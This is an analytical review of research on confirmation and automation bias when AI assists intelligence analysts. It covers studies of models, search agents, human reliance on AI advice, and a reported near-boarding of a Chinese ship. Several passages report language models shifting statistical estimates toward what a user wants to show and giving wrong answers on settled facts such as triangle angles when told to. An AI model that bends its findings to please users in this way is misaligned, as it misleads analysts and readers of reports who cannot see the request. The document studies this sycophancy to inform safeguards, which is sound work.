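Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, measured how far the wording of a request can steer models given the same evidence. They invented five years of prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so they knew the mergers' true effect. Prices rose by about 8 per cent in cardiology, 10 in maternity and 7 in emergency care because of the mergers, which had no effect in three other departments, so the average rise was about 4 per cent. Fourteen models analysed the data with statistical software in response to three versions of the request. One asked them to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that" and continued with the claim that prices rise or the claim that they don't. With repeats, and a second copy of the data relabelled as shops, this produced 2,160 analyses.

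The models that gave the most accurate estimates under the neutral request often shifted them the most under pressure from the user. When the user wanted to show no increase, the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero, although the data had not changed. The other ten models (GPT-5 Mini, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 Fast and three older Gemini models) tended to be less accurate and to shift their estimates less.

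A user who writes "I want to show" may be asking for an advocate's brief, and a model that supplies one may have read the data correctly. That is reasonable in legal work but hard to defend in intelligence fusion, where readers of the finished report see the conclusion but not the request. The result is also no reason to prefer weak models, since a model can give steady answers because it misses the effect whatever the user asks. The sample had only 14 models, and the newest were also the most accurate, so the pattern may come from how companies trained that generation rather than from accuracy itself.

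Models' answers change much more when a prompt gives them a goal than when it only states an opinion. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Apertus 70B on ten topics. Each prompt stated a belief, for example that abortion is justified or that the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees, and asked for a yes or a no. Half of the prompts also gave the model a goal, which was to concentrate on evidence for the belief or on evidence against it. The prompts pushed toward opposite answers equally often, so a model that ignored the push would still match it half the time.

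The models followed an explicit instruction between 59 per cent of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84 per cent (Gemini 3 Pro). When given only a stated belief, they went along with it 47 to 57 per cent of the time, and only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano were clearly above half. The paper's discussion names Claude instead of Qwen, but its figures put Claude at 51.5 per cent, and chance could explain that difference from half.

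The instructions also swayed answers about settled facts. When asked what a triangle's angles add up to, the models followed the instruction 75 per cent of the time. If they were always right when the instruction pointed towards the truth, they were wrong about half the time when it pointed away. Some justified the wrong answer by citing curved surfaces, where the angles do add up to a different total. More reasoning before the answer made no real difference. Reasonable arguments for either side are far easier to make from an intelligence file than in geometry.

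The results of an older and much larger test are more reassuring. For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models to variants of 220 scenarios. Averaged across eight biases, between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of answers were biased, depending on the model, but confirmation bias was among those the models showed least. Twenty-nine of the 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the confirming answer less than 10 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it about 14 per cent of the time, and the smallest Qwen model about 60 per cent.

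The form of the questions probably explains much of the contrast. Knipper and colleagues illustrate confirmation bias with a patient who assumes he has flu, hears from a doctor that it might be strep throat, and must decide which medicine to ask for. The contrary evidence is already in the question, and nobody has told the model which answer they want. People also seem to do better in this situation than when they have to choose what to look for, as the studies of Dutch analysts and risk experts suggested.

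### When the model has to find the evidence

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a game in 1960 that isolates how people search for evidence. The player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a secret rule and proposes other triples to find out what the rule is. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which fits. But the rule is any three numbers in rising order, so every triple that matches their guess will also fit the rule. The player has to try a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, to discover that the guess is too narrow.

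Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play 80 games of this type, with various rules and up to 45 rounds each. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ-32B, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3. They ran each Qwen3 model with and without written reasoning before each answer, for eleven set-ups in all.

Every set-up favoured triples that fitted its current guess, and triples that broke the guess made up between 12 and 42 per cent of the tests. In Wason's experiment, people who got the rule right at the first attempt had tried nearly two contrary triples for every one that fitted their guess, while those who got it wrong had tried about one contrary triple for every four that fitted. The models' success ranged from 6 per cent of games for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and set-ups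 that tried more contrary triples tended to succeed more often. Extra reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33 to 41 per cent, even though its share of contrary tests fell from a third to about an eighth.

Testing a guess with examples that fit it is not always a mistake. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can refute it, and psychologists have made this objection to Wason's interpretation since the 1980s. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, for which such tests often fail to expose a wrong guess. Fusion often resembles their game, because the facts that make someone look like a plotter, such as photographs or a trip abroad, also fit a much larger group of innocent people.

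Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, most of them newer, on a task closer to an analyst's. They built fictional archives of 19 to 29 short documents, some supporting the right answer and others a wrong one. Each model could take up to eight steps to search the archive and open documents. The researchers compared runs in which the user offered no theory with runs in which the user proposed the wrong answer. The table gives the effect of the wrong theory in percentage points. A minus sign means the model did slightly better with it.

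| Model | Loss of correct answers | Drop in runs whose searches found opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |

Claude Fable 5 also took part, but too many of its responses were missing for a fair comparison.

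Some newer models resist a user's wrong theory, and others are badly misled by it. The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong at the search stage, because their queries often stopped returning any opposing document. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found opposing documents as often as before, but they went wrong later, when they left those documents unopened or read them and still gave the wrong answer.

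The good results for Anthropic's newer models do not prove that the company has fixed the steering that Allen and Peterson found in Claude Opus 4.5. A user who holds a mistaken theory puts a different kind of pressure on a model than a user who wants a particular result, and nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models. The archives were also tiny, and a contrary document would be much easier to miss among millions of real records.

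The models that withstood a wrong theory were still sensitive to the order of the search results. In a separate test with only three steps, Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of two documents on the first page of results. Placing the misleading document above the correct one raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer by 26 percentage points for Opus 5, 15 for Sonnet 5 and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. Opus 5 mostly erred by stopping too early. With the misleading document on top, it never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs in which it opened the correct document, but did so in 43 per cent of the 142 runs in which it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in two thirds of runs even after opening the correct document.

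Many search tools rank documents by how closely they match the query, so if a leading question contains the analyst's theory, documents that agree with it will tend to come first. A long investigation can make the bias worse. Some models were less likely to change their approach after a record of ten fruitless steps than after an equally long neutral record.

Checking the facts does not fully protect a model from bias. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges able to verify a result still gave up some correct verdicts after reading a false earlier assessment. Simple remedies reduced this effect but did not remove it.

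### Where AI has helped

The most relevant evidence that AI improves an analyst's work comes from the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence half an hour to answer a commander's questions about the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit an insurgent store of poison gas. The participants all worked from the same 50 news articles, about a third of them unrelated to the attack.

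Fourteen of the soldiers, chosen at random, had a tool that answered questions with references to the articles, summarised them, and marked names and places. The other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts did the same tasks without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average, and their answers served as the standard.

The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the others. Their estimates of how likely various claims were to be true were about 18 per cent closer to the experts', a difference that was barely statistically significant. They were no more confident in their judgements than the other group.

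The gains came mainly on questions with a short factual answer. Confirmation bias can affect answers most when they require an argument from ambiguous or contradictory reports. On those questions the AI group scored a little higher, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

The AI search gave wrong answers to two trick questions because it always found some passage that might fit what the question presupposed. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, though none had. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without any release of poison gas, though there were none. An analyst who already suspected an ally's involvement could have taken the first answer as confirmation.

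The Munich experiment measured how closely participants agreed with experts, so a tool that brought people closer to the experts' view of a disputed event would score well even if the experts were wrong. The researchers did not measure confirmation bias, or record whether the soldiers with AI looked at both accounts of the attack more evenly. AI may still reduce the bias indirectly by saving time, because somebody who gets through more reports in half an hour has more chances to find one that contradicts a first impression.

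A legal experiment shows more directly that a model can ignore something that sways professionals. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. A sympathetic but legally irrelevant portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model. It had not influenced students either, so the model did better than experienced judges but no better than students. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a sympathetic defendant is a different kind of influence from a user who wants a particular answer.

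Trials with working analysts are scarce, and none published by late 2026 appears to have measured whether AI makes them more or less prone to confirmation bias. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgements about whether images were real or made by AI. Training improved their accuracy, which should help them reject forged evidence.

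### Hiding the theory, asking for a rival, asking twice

One remedy is to withhold the analyst's theory from the system that collects the evidence. The analyst would give a model Weber's name and date of birth and ask for a timeline of everything the records contain. The analyst would bring in the suspicion about the reservoir only after the timeline was complete.

Xiao and Yu's experiment in effect tests this remedy, because some runs included the user's wrong theory and others included none. The GPT-5.6 models' accuracy was more than 40 points higher without the theory, while Opus 5's showed no detectable difference. Other researchers have hidden the user's view for only part of the work. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes down its claims and its confidence before it reads the user's reply, so that it gives way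 less often merely to please. In a related method, Christian and Mazor's "Self-Blinding", a fresh copy of the model gives its judgement before it sees anything that might bias it.

Hiding a theory completely from the AI is hard, because asking for Weber's chemical purchases reveals most of it. Hiding a correct theory also makes the search longer, because the AI lacks a good lead. A sensible compromise might be to run the blind search first, then the informed one, and keep both results.

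Analysts can also ask the model for the strongest rival explanation. Jhaveri and colleagues tested two such instructions, both borrowed from experiments on people. One told the model to pick a property of its last triple and build a triple with the opposite property. The other asked it to find two rules, the hidden rule and its complement, so that a triple that broke one would fit the other. Averaged over both instructions, the six set-ups with a reasoning stage found the rule in 56 per cent of games, compared with 42 per cent with neither instruction. The five set-ups without a reasoning stage found it in 19 per cent of games with neither instruction, 25 per cent with the opposite-property instruction and 13 per cent with the two-rule instruction.

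The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on its own play under the instruction about opposites, so that it would play the same way without the instruction. The trained model did better at a different puzzle and at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60 per cent of one set of competition problems, up from 33 per cent before training. Qwen3-32B improved by too little to rule out chance.

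Instructions to look for opposing evidence are less dependable when a model has to search an archive. In exploratory tests, Xiao and Yu found that such instructions could lead a model to open more opposing documents but answer less accurately. In other cases, accuracy improved even though the model opened almost no additional opposing documents. An agency therefore may not be able to judge whether its system has become more accurate by counting how often it consults them.

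The results of Adas and colleagues point to another weakness, which is that models will often argue against a true belief on request. A fluent rival explanation is therefore not evidence for the rival, but it can suggest things to check, such as whether the contractor in the Illinois pump case had been travelling. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) builds the search for rivals into a system for diagnosing problems, which keeps several possible causes open and adjusts their plausibility cautiously as evidence arrives. Its evaluation separately measures whether the list of candidates included the true cause and whether the system finally chose it, both of which an agency would also want to know.

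Allen and Peterson propose asking the same question in confirming, disconfirming and neutral forms, a check that needs no special software. For Weber, the analyst would ask a model in one session to show that he was planning an attack, in a fresh session to show that he was not, and in a third to say what he was doing. If the conclusions differ, something other than the file is influencing them. Nobody seems to have tested whether this check improves analysts' judgements. Allen and Peterson's own data suggest that it would detect such influence, because the best models' estimates generally diverged when the models were given opposite goals.

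Opposed framings are a worse way to reach an answer. The two framings may not bias the estimates equally, so the midpoint between the two estimates can be well off the truth. Agreement among all three versions also proves little if the file is wrong, since they will share its errors.

Some evidence also supports simpler habits. Knipper and colleagues advise users to avoid leading language, although their experiment varied the amount of detail in the prompts, not their slant. Stating the task clearly raised the models' resistance to confirmation bias only from 87.0 to 89.6 per cent. For a small file, an analyst can skip the search and give the model every document in full. When Xiao and Yu did so, the order of the documents had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. That comparison changed more than the order, since the models no longer had to decide what to open, but this precaution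 takes almost no effort for a file the size of Weber's.

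## When do people trust AI advice too much or too little?

A model that contradicts an analyst's wrong theory, as some newer models do, is useful only if the analyst believes it. Suppose the analyst at the fusion centre has decided that the two Paul Webers are one man, and the software then reports that they are different men. The analyst can change the answer or keep it, and either choice could be a mistake.

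Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers define overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust. An analyst who claims to distrust the software but copies its answers may therefore be relying on it too much. Both definitions depend on how accurate the machine is, so seeing whether a person took the advice is not enough to diagnose either mistake.

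### Judge, take advice, judge again

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question to which the researcher knows the right answer, receives advice and answers again. If the person's first answer was right and they switched to wrong advice, the advice did harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, calls these cases "negative consultations" and explains how to measure automation bias by counting them. If the first answer was wrong and the person rejected right advice, the case counts towards algorithm aversion. Without the first answer, the researcher could blame the advice for a mistake the person would have made alone.

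Suppose an analyst working alone is right in 70 per cent of cases about whether two records belong to one person, the software is right in 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both would be right in 630, only the software in 270, only the analyst in 70, and neither in 30.

| Analyst's first answer | Software's advice | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 630 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 |
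| Wrong | Right | 270 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

An analyst who always follows the software's advice is right 900 times but makes 70 errors that a researcher could count as automation bias, while one who never follows it makes none of those errors but is right only 700 times. To do better than 900, the analyst has to tell good advice from bad. An analyst who rejected half of the 70 wrong corrections would beat 900 only if they rejected fewer than 35 of the 270 right ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test should measure both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone.

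The standard experiment presents advice on every question it scores, so it cannot detect errors that people make because an automated system gave no alert. These are called errors of omission. For example, if no program had flagged the dismissed technician's letter to the water company, an analyst who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have made one.

### Nine countries, then West Point

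*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) reports the largest such experiment on a security task. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

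In most rounds, participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst after giving their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers after receiving advice 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete novices are wary of AI, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this. A human analyst described as well tested persuaded people more often than an algorithm described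 the same way, but an algorithm described as still in testing persuaded them more often than a human described as still in training.

The curve is weaker evidence of bias than its name suggests, because it counts good and bad changes alike. Participants were right in 53 per cent of the practice rounds, little better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing ought to listen to a well-tested adviser. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI experience, so the expert end of the curve depends on a small group.

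Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice, and at which of their answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong after AI advice. About half of these changes were improvements among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing more about AI may therefore have helped people choose which advice to take.

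Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US military academy. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture.

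| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Score for AI knowledge and experience (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
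| "Algorithm aversion", share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The cadets gave way to wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex. However, the cadets were less easily swayed by advice from humans as well as AI. In the comparison of advisers, they changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice, compared with 12.1 and 11.1 per cent for the public. (The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the paper does not explain the difference.) The result is therefore better evidence that cadets stick to their judgements than that they have a special understanding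 of AI.

The figures for algorithm aversion are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They count 229 rejections, but the AI was right in only about half of the 516 rounds, so cadets would have turned down well over 80 per cent of its correct advice. Cadets who got 77 per cent right in practice can hardly have started with a wrong answer that often. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI. The published figures do not show how often cadets started out wrong, so the real rate of aversion is unknown.

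The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as the kind of justified confidence that West Point tries to teach, and it is a sensible habit when the credentials are true. In the experiment, however, the "well-tested" adviser was no more reliable, because the researchers chose at random when the advice would be right. If a supplier overstated how well it had tested its software, officers with this habit would be easier to mislead.

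Kahn and colleagues think that military training and teaching about AI may explain the cadets' resistance, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in having chosen a military career, and they answered three years later, when chatbots had become familiar. In the combined sample, people's AI background did not predict whether they gave in to wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

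### How a more accurate system can let more errors through

Suppose a system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the analyst who checks it catches 8 of those errors, so 2 get through. A better version is wrong in only 4 cases, but the analyst checks less carefully because it has been right nearly every time, and catches only 1 error, so 3 get through. The better system would let fewer errors through only if the analyst still caught more than half of them.

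People seem to become less watchful when automation is dependable. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Part of the cause may be the constancy rather than the accuracy, since occasional visible failures remind people to check the system. The review is good evidence that people catch fewer errors with a dependable system. It doesn't show that an intelligence agency would release more wrong reports after buying a better one, because that also depends on how many errors the better system avoids.

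Some of this decline in checking is reasonable. If a check takes ten minutes and the software is wrong in one case out of ten, the analyst finds an error for every 100 minutes of work. If it is wrong in one case out of a hundred, finding an error takes about 17 hours. An agency might gladly spend 17 hours to prevent a wrongful search, but an analyst with a queue of cases is unlikely to do so without being told to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

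Agencies could try to save effort by sending people only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions for which a model had low confidence. The model had answered 46 of them correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people the model's leading answers made them more accurate on the questions it had got right, but brought no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong, where independent human judgement was most needed. People who saw the model's output adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

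What an AI assistant shows people can matter more than whether they get its help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of an assistant with people who were checking facts, again on cases where the model was unsure. Some versions helped most when the assistant was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Only the version that showed the evidence the assistant had found, without its verdict, helped without doing harm. When the model was right, people who saw the evidence were correct 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without it. When the model was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. For Weber's analyst, the equivalent would be seeing the two birth dates side by side instead of a message that the records match.

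In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI did no better with explanations than when they saw only its answer and confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, suggests a reason. Explanations that showed coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were good predictors of a right answer, but people relied more on surface features such as quotations.

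### When people overrate what they already know

In that question-answering study, people made both kinds of error fairly rarely. They missed correct AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they started out right. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. People can therefore trust one machine too much and ignore another for the same reason, because they favour advice that agrees with them. For an analyst with a suspicion, this is confirmation bias, with the software's agreement treated as evidence.

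People can also give AI too little weight because they overrate their own information. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviews the economist Alex Moehring about an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone. Some overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. Moehring and his colleagues compared the fact-checkers' judgements with those of someone combining the information by Bayes' rule. Most of the gap arose because fact-checkers acted as if their own information were more accurate than it was.

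Analysts who underrate the AI and analysts who overrate themselves can reach the same wrong judgment. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, the analyst's own evidence favours it by 3 to 1, and the AI's reading counts against it by 9 to 1. The correct odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. If the analyst treats their own evidence as four times stronger than it is, the odds become 12 to 9, or 57 per cent. If the analyst instead treats the AI's reading as only a quarter as strong as it is, the result is also 57 per cent. The remedies differ, because the first analyst should see a record of their own past errors and the second a record of the AI's successes.

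Moehring's other experiment found too little trust in AI advice. More than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with a tool trained on about a quarter of a million images. The tool alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy. They moved towards its assessments, but by less than its accuracy justified. Overconfidence in their own readings explained almost none of this.

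The radiologists also counted the same information twice. They treated the tool's assessment as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were looking at. Seeing the assessment made them more accurate when the tool was confident, but less accurate when it was uncertain. An analyst could make the same mistake with a model's assessment of a file the analyst has also read.

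People sometimes use AI advice well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used a list of requirements to check legal requests for judgment against parties that had not responded. The AI assistant did better than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who used it caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following the wrong recommendations they missed. Checking a document against one requirement at a time is probably easier than judging whether a man with a camera is dangerous.

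Higher stakes may make people more reluctant to rely on AI. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a system that recommends military targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

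This result is important because the participants were military personnel and the interface copied a real one. But the participants approved fewer strikes on a machine's recommendation than on an officer's, which shows only that they trusted the machine less than the officer. They could still have trusted both too much. The detailed information removed this difference, but that doesn't show it made approvals more accurate.

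Reports from the field seem to suggest the opposite. A passage from the paper, quoted by a reader beneath Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), mentions accounts that operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli target-recommendation system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later press reporting, think those accounts were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how confident commanders required the system to be before they would act. If so, much of the responsibility lies with whoever set that threshold, and an experiment on individual operators would miss their role.

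Courts provide rare evidence from real decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores, describes a randomised field trial with 1,891 cases in which the scores made no detectable difference to outcomes. The review also found no sign in existing studies that judges used such systems as a shortcut. These findings are reassuring about automation bias but not about too little trust, because outcomes could also stay the same if judges ignored useful scores.

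### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The official record supports part of this account.

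The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up a military identification signal and reported an F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from another aircraft at the airport, because the operator's equipment was still set to listen there and the setting did not follow a moving target automatically. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, a sailor checked the flight schedule in a dark room, had to allow for a time-zone difference, and did not find the Airbus's flight.

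The captain then asked about the approaching aircraft by its old track number, 4474, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of track 4474, but the system had moved the airliner to 4131 and given 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. The ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing and sending only a civilian signal. As with the two Paul Webers, one label had referred to two things, and a correct fact about one was treated as evidence against the other.

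The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data. It also includes a statement by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no such identification from the system to reject. Already expecting an attack, they overlooked correct altitude data and accepted a colleague's report that contradicted it. The system's reuse of a track number had also misled them, so they relied on Aegis both too much and too little within a few minutes.

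David Carlson, commander of another American ship, USS Sides, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He saw it climbing gradually, with no fighter's radar emissions and no reaction when he pointed his missile radar at it. He assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture because it had Aegis, and did not pass on his conclusion. That is perhaps the clearest case of excessive trust in a machine that day, although Carlson was not using Aegis himself.

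Crowe thought that the mistakes probably did not change the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. Time pressure helps explain the decision, but Carlson faced the same aircraft and read it correctly. Crowe also suggested that Aegis should show directly on its large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The crew had accurate altitude data, but that display did not directly show that the aircraft was climbing, a fact that contradicted their theory.

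### Cadets and survey respondents as stand-ins for analysts

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that ordinary people should answer an aircraft identification task no differently from the junior personnel who do this work. The West Point study is evidence against this, since the cadets were far better at the task than the public and gave way to wrong advice less than half as often. Results from the public are therefore not a safe guide to how soldiers behave, and the cadets' results are no safer a guide to analysts, who are older, specialise in evidence and may have used one system for years.

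Experience could shift the results in either direction. The radiologists were professionals and still gave a good tool too little weight. But an analyst who has watched a program succeed every day for a year may stop checking it, and a twelve-minute survey with ten rounds is too short to show that. The experiments also made the AI wrong about half the time, so they show how people treat an adviser that is described impressively but performs poorly. Accurate systems pose a different danger, because people may stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

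The tasks also differed. A cadet could answer within seconds by comparing a wing with a guide, and the researchers knew the correct answer. Weber's analyst had hours to think about ambiguous records, but would probably never have learned the truth if the police had not searched the flat. The cadets also had nothing to lose by a wrong answer, and the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

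Simulations come closer to real work than surveys. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants into realistic scenarios about lethal force and observed what they did. They warn against assuming that people will always consider the information an AI system gives them. An experiment that requires every participant to read the advice before continuing would miss cases where people ignore it.

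The experiments are good evidence that people trust AI advice both too much and too little, and that the way a system presents its advice affects both errors. They give no usable estimate of how often either error occurs in a fusion centre. Testing working analysts is possible, since Heerma van Voss and colleagues recruited most of one European country's national risk analysts for their study of confirmation bias. An agency could also run the standard experiment during ordinary work. Its software would record the analyst's answer before showing its own, then record the analyst's final answer. When the correct answer later became known, the agency could count how often the advice had corrected an analyst's mistake and how often it had misled one.

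## How does a wrong AI answer become an accepted intelligence report?

In the experiments on advice, people knew whether a recommendation came from a machine or a human analyst, and they could reject it. Readers of an intelligence report may not know that AI helped produce it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only shortly before the planned operation.

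### A manifest, a chatbot and an aborted boarding

Lillis and Cohen revealed on CNN on 18 September 2026 that an AI error had nearly led the US to intercept a Chinese ship. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how it happened. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI write this up in the usual format of an intelligence report, which circulated in the military. Officials halted the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence more closely.

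CNN relied on four unnamed people, and not all of them vouched for every detail. According to CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

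The news outlets around the world that ran the story were all repeating CNN, so their agreement adds no evidence. At least one of them changed the story, apparently by misreading one sentence. CNN reported that officials examining the analyst's work discovered that AI had generated the report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits the discovery to the analyst, who had made the error.

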